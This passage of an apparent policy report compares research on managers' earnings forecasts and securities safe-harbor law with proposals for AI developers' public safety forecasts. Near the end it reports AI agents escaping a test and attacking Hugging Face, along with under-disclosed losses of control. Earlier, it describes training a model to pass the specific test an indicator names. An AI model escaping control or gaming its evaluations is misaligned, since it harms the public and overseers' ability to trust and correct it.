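Investors believe bad-news forecasts more readily than good-news ones, probably because managers seldom gain by announcing bad news. The errors that Rogers and Stocken measured suggest that investors trust bad-news forecasts too much. Managers who forecast disappointing profits tended to understate the shortfall. Investors immediately allowed for the likely bias in good-news forecasts, but they took bad-news forecasts at face value and corrected the price only over the next month or so. Stocken advises looking for managers' incentives behind both kinds of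 forecast, according to Knowledge at Wharton. An AI developer that admits to a weakness in its safeguards may likewise be understating it.

According to Miller, studies have consistently found that investors also respond more to forecasts that give a specific figure or range than to vaguer ones.

Forecasts are also more believable when outsiders trust the figures that will settle them. *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure* covers companies in 30 countries outside the United States. Those that committed to stricter audits, for example by hiring one of the four largest audit firms, issued forecasts more often, and their share prices reacted more strongly to them. García Osma, Guillamón Saorín and Mercado, in *Conditional Conservatism and Management Earnings Forecasts*, found similar reactions to forecasts from companies with cautious accounts, which record bad news sooner than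 good news.

Companies with strict auditors may be more trustworthy in other ways, so the audits may not be the only reason people believe their forecasts. Still, the pattern suggests that a developer could give outsiders more reason to believe its next forecast by choosing a resolver that demands strong evidence before ruling that an indicator came true.

### Track records

Investors also consider whether a company's earlier forecasts were accurate. Miller, describing an earlier version of Hutton and Stocken's *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (2021), reports that share prices respond more strongly to a forecast when the company has often been right before. Investors may trust a company with a strong record so fully that its share price doesn't move when the actual earnings come out. They also believe such a company when its forecast is far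 from what they had expected. Companies that forecast frequently also get a stronger response.

Investors' trust is partly in the individual manager, rather than only the company. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* found that share prices react more to forecasts from managers whose own past forecasts were accurate. If the same is true of AI developers, one that replaces its chief executive or head of safety may lose part of its credibility.

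A record can be useful even if the forecasts were wrong. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2013) argue that consistency matters as well as accuracy, because readers can correct for an error that is always the same. Suppose developer A always finishes its safety projects three months late, while developer B finishes anywhere between three months early and three months late. B's dates are closer to the truth on average, but A's are easier to use because readers can add three months. This works only until A changes its habits, for example by setting later dates because it knows readers adjust them.

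The evidence is mixed on whether past errors predict future ones. In the American sample, a company's previous error did not reliably predict its next one, but more than a third of the forecasts had no earlier forecast to compare with. In Japan, where nearly every company has a record of past forecasts, companies that had been more optimistic in the past tended to be more optimistic later.

Stocken worked out in 2000 when a long record should be enough to keep a manager honest. In his model, nobody can directly verify what the manager knows, and a forecast is cheap talk. The manager will still tell the truth almost always if three conditions hold:

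- The manager is patient enough to value future credibility over a quick gain.
- Investors judge the manager's forecasts over a long enough period.
- The earnings report is a good enough guide to whether the manager told the truth.

### How managers make their forecasts come true

Managers can make a forecast come true by changing the reported result. Miller cites Ron Kasznik (1999), who found that managers adjust their accounts to meet their own forecasts. For example, managers who forecast a profit of $100 million but are heading for $97 million could assume that fewer customers will fail to pay, and so report $100 million without receiving any more cash. The forecast then looks more accurate than it was. Miller cautions that these managers might have adjusted their accounts to meet another target if they hadn't published a forecast.

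*Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* found that analysts depart from managers' guidance when they suspect such adjustments. Their forecasts are then further from the reported profit but closer to what the profit would have been without the adjustments.

An AI developer could do something similar by training a model to pass the particular test named in an indicator. The resolver would then rule that the indicator came true, and a skeptic who had predicted failure would look wrong despite being right about the model.

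Managers can also make expectations easier to beat by lowering their forecasts. If analysts expect $2.00 per share, a cautious forecast might persuade them to expect $1.90, and the company can then beat expectations with $1.93. Japanese managers appear to both lower their forecasts and adjust their results. Charoenwong and colleagues found that unusually many companies reported profits just above their public forecasts, but not just above the forecasts they had given the government. Investors did not fully account for this. When a company had been more pessimistic in public than in private, its share price tended to rise when it announced its actual earnings.

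Managers can also gain by timing their forecasts. Companies often pay them partly in options to buy shares later at the price on the day the company grants the options, so a lower price that day makes the options worth more. In his review, Miller describes evidence that managers tend to publish bad-news forecasts before that day and hold back good news until after it.

Research described by the American Accounting Association traces some of the bias in companies' forecasts to their internal budgets. Department managers ask for budgets they can easily meet, especially if their pay depends on the results, and the company bases its public forecast on those budgets. A safety team that expects to be judged on a deadline could pad its estimate in the same way, and the developer's leaders might publish the date without knowing it was padded.

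*Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* concluded that when managers choose what to forecast, they care more about whether they can control the outcome than about whether outsiders can verify it. AI developers might therefore accept outside checks fairly readily on things they control, such as when they will finish a round of testing, but they may be more reluctant to forecast how dangerous their models will be.

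Harsher penalties for missed forecasts may not make managers more honest. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Executive Risk-Taking Incentives in Voluntary Disclosure Accuracy*, found that managers who were due more severance pay made more accurate forecasts. One explanation is that they had less to fear from admitting bad news. An AI developer that expects severe punishment for a miss may put more effort into choosing easy indicators or disguising the result.

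Finally, managers can stop forecasting. Companies that publicly gave up quarterly guidance had generally been performing poorly, according to research that Miller reviewed. After stopping, they did not invest more for the long term, despite critics' hopes that companies without guidance would think further ahead. Analysts' forecasts of their earnings also became less accurate. A developer whose indicators were going badly would have a similar reason to withdraw them, so the proposal puts withdrawals on the public record.

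### Where the comparison breaks down

A company's audited profit combines all its revenue and expenses into one figure, under accounting rules that outsiders know. No equivalent figure exists for the safety of an AI model, which can pass fifty tests and then fail in a way that nobody thought to test. A resolver can establish whether a developer ran its tests on time, or whether a model scored below a threshold, but neither result proves that the model is safe.

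This also weakens the lesson from the 2003 study. Sales and costs are parts of profit, so a manager who forecasts them correctly comes close to forecasting profit correctly. A safety indicator is much less closely tied to the pledge it supports. A developer could meet every deadline for its security upgrades and still lose its model weights to a thief who found another way in. Outsiders might reasonably give such indicators less weight than investors gave to sales forecasts.

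AI developers also have fewer chances to build a track record. A company that reports its earnings every quarter has forty results after ten years, all measured in much the same way. A developer releases a major model perhaps a few times a year, and both the models and the tests change between releases. Stocken's condition that outsiders judge the forecasts over a long period would therefore be hard to meet. His condition that the forecaster be patient might also fail, because a developer that expects an enormous gain from being first may care little whether people believe it afterwards.

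Investors who lose money on a misleading forecast can trust the company less afterward, but people may not survive a developer's mistake about a catastrophic risk. A developer's indicators therefore need to let people judge its reliability from smaller events that come well before a disaster, such as whether it fixed a known security flaw by its own deadline.

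## Does protection from lawsuits make forecasts more honest?

When a company misses its forecast and its share price falls, shareholders may sue, claiming that the managers misled them. Fear of these lawsuits discourages lying, but it also gives honest managers a reason not to forecast, because shareholders may call a sincere forecast a lie if it turns out badly wrong. A law that protects forecasters from these lawsuits could therefore lead to more honest forecasts, more dishonest ones, or both.

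The lawsuits are expensive even when the company wins. In a sample of 654 US lawsuits over earnings disclosures between 2001 and 2015, 53% were dismissed, but dismissal took almost two years on average. The median settlement was $9.5 million.

Managers can be sued even if they stay silent. In 43% of those lawsuits, shareholders complained that managers had given no warning of bad results. In the other 57%, managers had given a warning, but shareholders complained that it was too weak or too late. A manager who expects bad results has to weigh the risk of speaking against the risk of staying silent, and a change in the law can affect the two risks differently.

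### More, more accurate or more optimistic?

Protection from lawsuits could change how much companies disclose, how accurate their forecasts are, and how optimistic those forecasts are. Any of these can change without the others. Suppose one company forecasts a profit of $110 million, another forecasts $90 million, and both earn $100 million. Each forecast is off by $10 million, but the errors cancel out, so the forecasts are not too optimistic on average. If both companies had forecast $110 million, their forecasts would have been just as inaccurate, but too optimistic on average.

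Managers can also sound optimistic through vague "soft talk", which researchers measure by counting positive and negative words.

Honesty is a separate question because it depends on whether managers believe what they publish. The Japanese study that compared public forecasts with confidential ones came close to measuring this. Research on lawsuits has had to infer honesty from how much managers publish, how inaccurate their forecasts are and how they word them.

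### How the 1995 safe harbor works

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995 to reduce frivolous shareholder lawsuits. The Act created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. A judge has to settle four things to decide whether the safe harbor protects a statement.

1. **Who made the statement.** The safe harbor covers companies that already file regular public reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and people acting for them. It also covers an outside reviewer whom the company hires to make a statement on its behalf, and banks that sell its shares, when they use information from the company.
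2. **Whether the statement is forward-looking.** Projections of sales, profits and other financial items count. So do management's plans and objectives for future operations, and the assumptions behind any of these. "We sold 40,000 pumps last year" does not count, because it was already true or false when the company published it.
3. **Whether an exclusion applies.** The safe harbor does not cover statements made in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. It also leaves out audited-style financial statements, takeover bids, offerings by "blank check" companies, and companies that a court or regulator has recently found to have broken the securities laws' rules against fraud.
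4. **Whether the statement qualifies for protection.** It qualifies if the company labeled it as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. It also qualifies if the investors who sued cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. (Statements too unimportant to matter to investors have protection as well.)

Suppose a company writes, "We expect to sell 50,000 pumps next year." Investors learn almost nothing if the company adds that "many factors could affect our sales." If it instead warns that it buys all its motors from one supplier, whose factory has closed twice this year, they have a reason to doubt the forecast. That second warning is much more likely to count as meaningful.

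Even if the company gave no useful warning, investors suing over its forecast must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast knowing that it was false or misleading. Proving that the officer was reckless, for example by ignoring obvious signs that the forecast was far too high, is not enough.

The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It also creates no duty to update a forward-looking statement. If a manager sincerely forecasts in January that the company will sell 50,000 units, then learns in March that the factory can make only 20,000, this part of the law does not require a correction, although other rules may.

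### Can a warning protect a lie?

The law joins its two main kinds of protection with "or". Read literally, it protects a company that gives a good enough warning, even if its managers knew the forecast was false. An executive could forecast 50,000 pumps knowing that the factory will never produce that many, add a good enough list of risks, and win in court.

Horwich's *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* argues that the safe harbor, read correctly, makes a meaningful warning a complete defense. Some courts agree. In *Harris v. Ivax* (1999), a federal appeals court in Atlanta held that the speaker's state of mind doesn't matter if the warning is meaningful. This rule has a practical advantage for honest companies, because a judge can compare a forecast with its warning by reading both, while working out what an executive believed may take years of argument over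 internal documents.

Other courts have kept the literal reading but set a stricter standard for the warning. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), a federal appeals court in New York found the company's warning too vague to protect it, partly because the company had left it unchanged as its losses grew. The company still won because the investors hadn't shown that its executives knew the statement was false.

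A company also loses this protection if it warns of a "possible" risk that it knows is already happening, according to the law firm Pillsbury's guide *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful*. In the example, the warning "Our factory may have difficulty meeting demand" would not protect the executive. This rule removes protection from many knowingly false forecasts, because managers who know that a forecast is false usually know of a specific fact that makes it false.

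Judges still have to decide which risks a company should have mentioned. In *Asher*, a court held that unless a warning had named the risk that materialized, investors were entitled to see company documents before the court could judge the warning. According to a defense lawyer at Paul, Weiss, some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting to avoid such disputes, but the safe harbor survived. Rosen and Carey, who also defend companies, nevertheless describe the law as "not completely settled" in *The Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements after Twenty Years*.

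The requirement seems to improve warnings. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of a lawsuit published more cautionary language, updated it more from year to year, and made it easier to read. Companies added warnings when the risk of a lawsuit rose but didn't remove them when it fell. A long list of risks may therefore reflect a company's legal history more than its present dangers. Companies that write better warnings also don't necessarily become more truthful about the forecast itself.

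### What happened after the Act?

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared forecasts from 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the Act. Afterwards, more of the companies published sales and earnings forecasts, and they published more forecasts on average. Neither the accuracy of the forecasts nor the average direction of their errors changed significantly.

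These results are encouraging for supporters of the safe harbor, because errors should have become larger and more optimistic if the Act had mainly led companies to exaggerate their forecasts. But technology companies were booming in the late 1990s and may have wanted to forecast more anyway. Johnson and her co-authors tried to allow for this by estimating each company's risk of a lawsuit before the Act, and found that disclosure rose more at companies with a higher risk. That makes the Act a more plausible cause, though the riskiest companies may also have had the most to gain from publicity in a boom.

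Besides protecting forecasts, the Act made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring in general, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the safe harbor.

*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2008) examines what companies did after 827 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2005, all after the Act. Once sued, the companies were less likely to publish an earnings forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. The forecasts they did publish extended less far into the future, were less likely to contain numbers, and gave wider ranges when they did. Their accuracy was not detectably different from what it had been before the period covered by the lawsuit.

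The companies thus seem to have made fewer statements that someone could later use against them. This is bad news for forward indicators, which need a number and a date. It also suggests that the safe harbor had not removed managers' fear of being wrong.

Lowry (2009) accepted that disclosure had fallen but questioned what the result showed, and later evidence supports that caution. After the 654 lawsuits from 2001 to 2015, the sued companies also published fewer forecasts than similar companies that had not been sued, but the whole decline was in good and neutral news. They warned of bad news more often and earlier than before, and some companies that had never published forecasts began to do so. The sued companies also became more likely to beat analysts' expectations, which suggests that some warnings served to lower those expectations.

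A lawsuit may therefore do more to make managers forecast cautiously than to stop them from forecasting. Investors get earlier warning of trouble, but the forecasts may also be deliberately too low.

Managers have some reason to think that publishing more is risky. *Disclosure and the outcome of securities litigation* found that judges were more likely to let a lawsuit proceed against a company that had published more in its press releases. More disclosure gives shareholders' lawyers more statements to challenge. But companies may also publish more when they are in serious trouble, and the trouble could explain both the additional disclosure and the stronger lawsuits.

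### When courts made lawsuits harder to win

Companies that shareholders sue differ from other companies, so it is hard to tell what the lawsuits caused. Court rulings offer a better test because they can change the risk of being sued for many companies at once, regardless of what those companies have published.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, made it harder to sue for securities fraud. Shareholders there now had to present facts strongly suggesting that managers had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) matched 467 companies in those states with 467 similar companies in other states and followed both groups for four years before and after the ruling.

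After the ruling, class actions, in which many shareholders sue together, fell 50% more in the Ninth Circuit than elsewhere, and companies there published fewer forecasts. The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) reports that companies in the Ninth Circuit and elsewhere had published about the same number of forecasts before the ruling. Three years after it, the Ninth Circuit companies averaged 2.5 a year and the others 3.5. The Ninth Circuit companies were also about 6% less likely to publish any forecast in a given year.

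The technology crash of 2000 might explain part of this gap, since it hit California hard. But in 2007 the Supreme Court replaced the Ninth Circuit's stricter standard with a more uniform one, and companies in that circuit became more likely to forecast again. A 2001 change in Nevada's corporate law that made it harder to sue managers also led to fewer forecasts. Unrelated events are unlikely to have pushed disclosure in the predicted direction all three times.

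The effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, studied the same two Ninth Circuit changes and reached a similar conclusion. They found that the quality of disclosure, as well as the quantity, fell when lawsuits became harder and rose when they became easier. The evidence on quality is mixed, though. After the 1999 ruling, annual reports from Ninth Circuit companies contained more numbers and fewer words, and the text was easier to read and less slanted.

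These results seem to contradict the technology study, in which forecasts became more common after protection was introduced. One explanation is that a safe harbor mainly lowers the legal risk of making a forecast, while the Ninth Circuit's ruling also lowered the risk of staying silent.

Suppose a manager learns in October that profits will be disappointing. If she says nothing, the company faces a 20% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $10 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. If she gives an early warning, the chance falls to 10% and the expected cost to $1 million. The warning also worries customers, which costs the company $0.7 million, but it is still worth giving because it saves $1 million in expected legal costs.

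Now suppose a court ruling halves the chance of a lawsuit whether the manager warns or stays quiet. The warning then saves only $0.5 million, so she stays quiet. If the law had instead fully protected the warning and left the chance of being sued for silence unchanged, the warning would have saved $2 million, and she would have had an even stronger reason to give it.

This explanation fits bad news best. It fits less well with the findings of Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), whose paper *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* studied the 2010 Supreme Court ruling *Morrison*. The ruling stopped shareholders who had bought their shares on foreign exchanges from suing in US courts, which reduced the potential cost of lawsuits for foreign companies listed both in the US and abroad. Those companies then disclosed less news, both good and bad. Perhaps investors believe good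 news less when managers face little punishment for lying, so managers gain less by publishing it, but the result doesn't establish this.

Contrary evidence comes from state laws that hinder derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf, but it is disputed. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found that companies published more earnings forecasts after their states adopted these laws. *The need to validate exogenous shocks* (Donelson, Kettell and colleagues, 2022) found that the laws had no meaningful effect on the number of derivative suits between 1996 and 2015, and no detectable effect on voluntary disclosure. If the laws didn't reduce lawsuits, studying them can't show what happens when lawsuits become rarer.

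### Does protection make companies sound more optimistic?

Earlier research had found that companies were more likely to be sued if their reports sounded positive. In *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?*, Cazier, Merkley and Treu (2020) separated statements about the future from other statements. Positive language about the future was much less closely related to later lawsuits than other positive language was, and on average the link was not significant. In two court circuits where judges had narrowed the safe harbor, however, companies that were more positive about the future did face more lawsuits.

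The difference between circuits is good evidence that the safe harbor protects companies from lawsuits, but it doesn't show whether their optimistic forecasts were sincere. A company may have honestly expected a good year, or it may have shifted its exaggerations from statements about the present to forecasts because forecasts carried less legal risk.

More direct evidence on optimism comes from companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports. Like AI developers' safety reports, many of these are published voluntarily, and companies choose much of the content. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Expected Shareholder Litigation Affect Corporate ESG Reporting?* (2024) describes a comparison between foreign companies that *Morrison* affected and foreign companies without a US listing. The ruling could greatly reduce damages, as in a case against the French company Vivendi, where it eliminated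 about $7 billion of an estimated $9 billion.

After the ruling, the affected companies used more optimistic words relative to pessimistic ones in their ESG reports. They also became less likely to publish a report, have an outside firm check it, or follow a common reporting standard. The changes in tone and publication were larger for companies from countries where it is hard for shareholders to sue.

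The researchers think companies published the reports partly as insurance, because investors may react less harshly to a scandal at a company with a good reputation. With less to fear from lawsuits, companies needed less of it. Companies with good news may also have been the ones that kept reporting, so the more optimistic tone doesn't prove dishonesty. Still, the decline in outside checks matters for safety pledges. Some developers might accept an outside resolver mainly because they fear the consequences of an unsupported claim, and broad legal protection would weaken that motive.

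### What SPACs can and can't tell us

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), also called blank-check companies, let investors see what companies would project under weaker legal constraints. A SPAC has no business of its own. It raises money from the public, then looks for a private company and merges with it, which makes that company publicly traded without its own IPO.

Companies rarely publish projections in an ordinary IPO, where the safe harbor doesn't apply and investors can sue over false statements without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. SPAC mergers included many projections, often several years ahead. The 1995 Act excluded offerings by blank-check companies from the safe harbor, but the SEC's definition of those companies covered only sellers of very cheap "penny" stock, which most SPACs didn't sell. SPAC lawyers therefore generally treated the merger projections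 as protected.

Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) found in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* that only about 35% of the companies whose later revenue they could observe had met or beaten their projections. If companies were as likely to exceed their projections as to fall short, about half would have met or beaten them. The lower rate is evidence that the projections were optimistic, but not necessarily that legal protection caused the optimism.

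Weaker and more speculative companies were more likely to choose a SPAC, partly because an ordinary IPO might have failed. Many had little revenue, so investors had to judge them by what the companies hoped to earn. A SPAC's sponsors usually lost their investment if they didn't complete a merger, so they had a reason to present any available company favorably. These companies might have published the same projections without a safe harbor. The protection was also uncertain, because in 2021 a senior SEC official publicly questioned whether the safe harbor covered the mergers.

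In January 2024 the SEC removed the doubt by changing its definition so that SPACs could no longer use the safe harbor. According to the law firm Cooley (2024), the SEC wanted to bring companies' legal obligations in these mergers closer to those in traditional IPOs. The SEC says the rules took effect on July 1, 2024.

No study appears to have shown whether projections have become more accurate since then. The effect would be hard to isolate, because the same rules made the private company legally responsible for the merger documents and required more disclosure about how it made its projections. The SPAC boom had also ended well before the rules took effect, and investors had become more skeptical.

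The rules may not last. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Says Rules on Blank-Check Companies to Be Reviewed* (2025) reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins considered them "rather controversial". A later SEC proposal on share offerings kept the view that a SPAC merger resembles an IPO, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, but the safe harbor's future is still uncertain.

Atkins has also suggested protecting silence rather than forecasts. His proposal would shield companies from lawsuits for failing to report how highly publicized events had affected them, as Corso (2026) reported in February in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*. Investors would already know about the event, but often not how badly it had hurt the company. The Ninth Circuit evidence suggests that managers are most likely to withhold bad news when silence becomes safer.

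### The United Kingdom's 2026 rules

Since January 19, 2026, the United Kingdom has let companies include "protected forward-looking statements" in a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors when it sells or lists its shares. This protection covers IPO prospectuses, which the American safe harbor excludes.

Under the general rule for prospectuses, a company that publishes a false statement must compensate investors unless it shows that it reasonably believed the statement was true. For a protected statement, investors must prove that the person responsible knew it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. If they are suing over an omission, they must prove dishonest concealment.

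| Protection | Sincere but careless forecast | Reckless forecast | Forecast known to be false | Covers IPOs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, with meaningful caution | Protected | Protected | Protected, if the court reads "or" literally | No |
| US, without meaningful caution | Protected | Protected | Not protected | No |
| UK, since January 2026 | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | Yes |

The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, decides which statements qualify for protection. A statement must be one that only later events can show to be true or false, and the company must identify it as protected and estimate when the event it describes will happen. The rules thus reward companies for giving a date, which is an essential part of a forward indicator, but they do not require a numerical threshold or an outside resolver.

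The regime is less than a year old, and many of the forecasts it covers can't be checked until 2027 or later. It may eventually provide a better test than SPACs did, because ordinary IPO companies can now publish protected forecasts. But the companies that choose to publish them may again differ from those that don't.

### Which kind of protection does the evidence favor?

The evidence favors protecting a specific forecast from lawsuits while keeping liability for lying about it and for hiding bad news. The evidence for making shareholder lawsuits harder in general is much weaker.

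The case against broad protection from lawsuits is moderately strong. Companies disclosed less after several separate legal changes made it harder to sue them, and in the Ninth Circuit they disclosed more when suing became easier again. The size of the effect on AI developers is unknown, because few of them have faced the kind of shareholder lawsuit that these studies cover.

The case for a narrow safe harbor is weaker. It rests mainly on one comparison of technology companies before and after 1995, which found that they made more forecasts afterward and that these were no less accurate. That is encouraging if the goal is more public forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts became more honest.

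Nobody has directly tested whether a safe harbor should exclude forecasts known to be false, as the British rules do. The argument for excluding them is that honest forecasters don't need protection for lies. The argument against is that an honest forecaster may still spend two years proving that it believed its forecast, while protection based on cautionary language can end the lawsuit sooner.

A forward indicator could shorten that dispute. When a developer published an indicator, it could also give the resolver a sealed copy of its internal forecast for the same event. If the indicator later failed and someone accused the developer of lying, the resolver could open the copy. A developer that had published a forecast of 80% would have a good defense if its internal forecast was 75%, but not if it was 20%, however carefully it had listed the risks.

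## What legal risk do AI developers run when they speak about future safety?

No general safe harbor covers what AI developers publish about the future safety of their models. If a developer misses a public safety goal, a state attorney general, a customer or a shareholder might sue, and each would have to prove something different. Courts have hardly begun to apply the laws behind such suits to AI safety, so the size of the risk is uncertain.

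### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers developers that have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The strictest rules apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and prohibits them from misleading people about whether they are following it. It also prohibits all the developers it covers, large or small, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single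 incident such as a biological attack or an escape from human control.

The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made "in good faith" that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a chief executive sincerely announces that outside testers will finish by June, without asking the security team, which knows that this is impossible. The executive acted in good faith, but a court might well find the statement unreasonable. The federal safe harbor of 1995 would protect an equally careless forecast to investors, because the executive did not know it was false.

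Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and only large developers have to pay them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was under debate.

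The good-faith exception covers statements but not the duty to comply with the framework. If a developer writes "Outside testers will finish by March 1, 2027" in its framework and they finish in April, the developer has failed to comply, even if it made the commitment sincerely. A vaguer commitment, such as "We aim to have outsiders test our models promptly", leaves the attorney general little to enforce.

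A developer can also change the date in February. SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but does not require it to wait before the change takes effect. The law therefore holds a developer to its current framework, which may differ from the one customers and legislators relied on.

Developers can keep ambitious goals out of the framework. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Missing a goal in the voluntary policy therefore probably does not in itself break the law, but the ban on misleading statements still applies to what Anthropic tells the public about catastrophic risk in that policy.

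Loose wording can help a developer answer a claim that it broke its own safety commitments, as an early dispute showed. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project claimed OpenAI had released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. If the framework had defined more precisely when the safeguards applied, either OpenAI or its critics would have had a much weaker argument.

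### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general will then be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by AEI, a Washington think tank. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

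Congress could override all three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June House draft that would override state laws for three years. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

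Neither draft had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the different state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard. A developer that makes a pledge for 2028 therefore can't be sure which law will apply when the pledge comes due.

### A required forecast in Europe

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to forecast their own models' risks. Its safety chapter has them divide severe risks into tiers. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must estimate when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the signatory must explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is.

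This is a required forecast about dangerous capabilities, but the public may never see it. Signatories put the estimate in their frameworks, which they give to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They have to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove sensitive details. Nobody has to judge later whether the estimate was right.

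*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to another forward-looking part of the code, Measure 7.1, which calls for a description of how the developer expects people to use a model, including to build or test other models. The paper recommends sharing sensitive details about such internal use privately with regulators and trusted outsiders, and publishing a summary.

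Developers may give more honest estimates in private. Japanese companies gave their government different forecasts from the ones they gave investors, and a developer might give the AI Office a date that it would not want customers or competitors to see. But a private estimate gives the public no reason to trust the developer unless someone eventually publishes it or at least reports how accurate it was.

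Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the EU's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for giving misleading information in response to a formal request. An honest estimate is not misleading just because it turns out to be wrong.

### Consumer-protection law

General laws against deceiving customers may be a greater risk to American developers than SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. States have similar laws, and California and Florida have used theirs to sue OpenAI.

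California's case followed an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, called this gap a mistake. SB 53 generally requires developers to report losing control of a model only if someone is hurt or the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

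On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its agents under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they had already escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

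OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that the case targeted something "every major AI lab" faced (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations. That is much less than SB 53's $1 million penalty, but a misleading assurance that reaches many customers might count as many violations. If a court found 10,000, the maximum penalty would be $25 million per defendant.

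Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Both states mainly object to what OpenAI told people about its existing products and practices, rather than to failed forecasts. Such deception is much easier to prove, because investigators can compare what the company said with what it was doing at the time.

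Frankness about danger can also lead to a lawsuit. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups agree that the danger is real ("Defendants are not wrong") and use the warnings as evidence that the companies know their products are unsafe and should have to stop.

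The groups want a court order rather than damages. They may have trouble getting one, since private plaintiffs under this law have to show that the unfair practice caused them to lose money or property. Even if the groups lose, a company's lawyers will have seen executives' forecasts of catastrophe quoted on the opening pages of a lawsuit.

### Safety statements in a share offering

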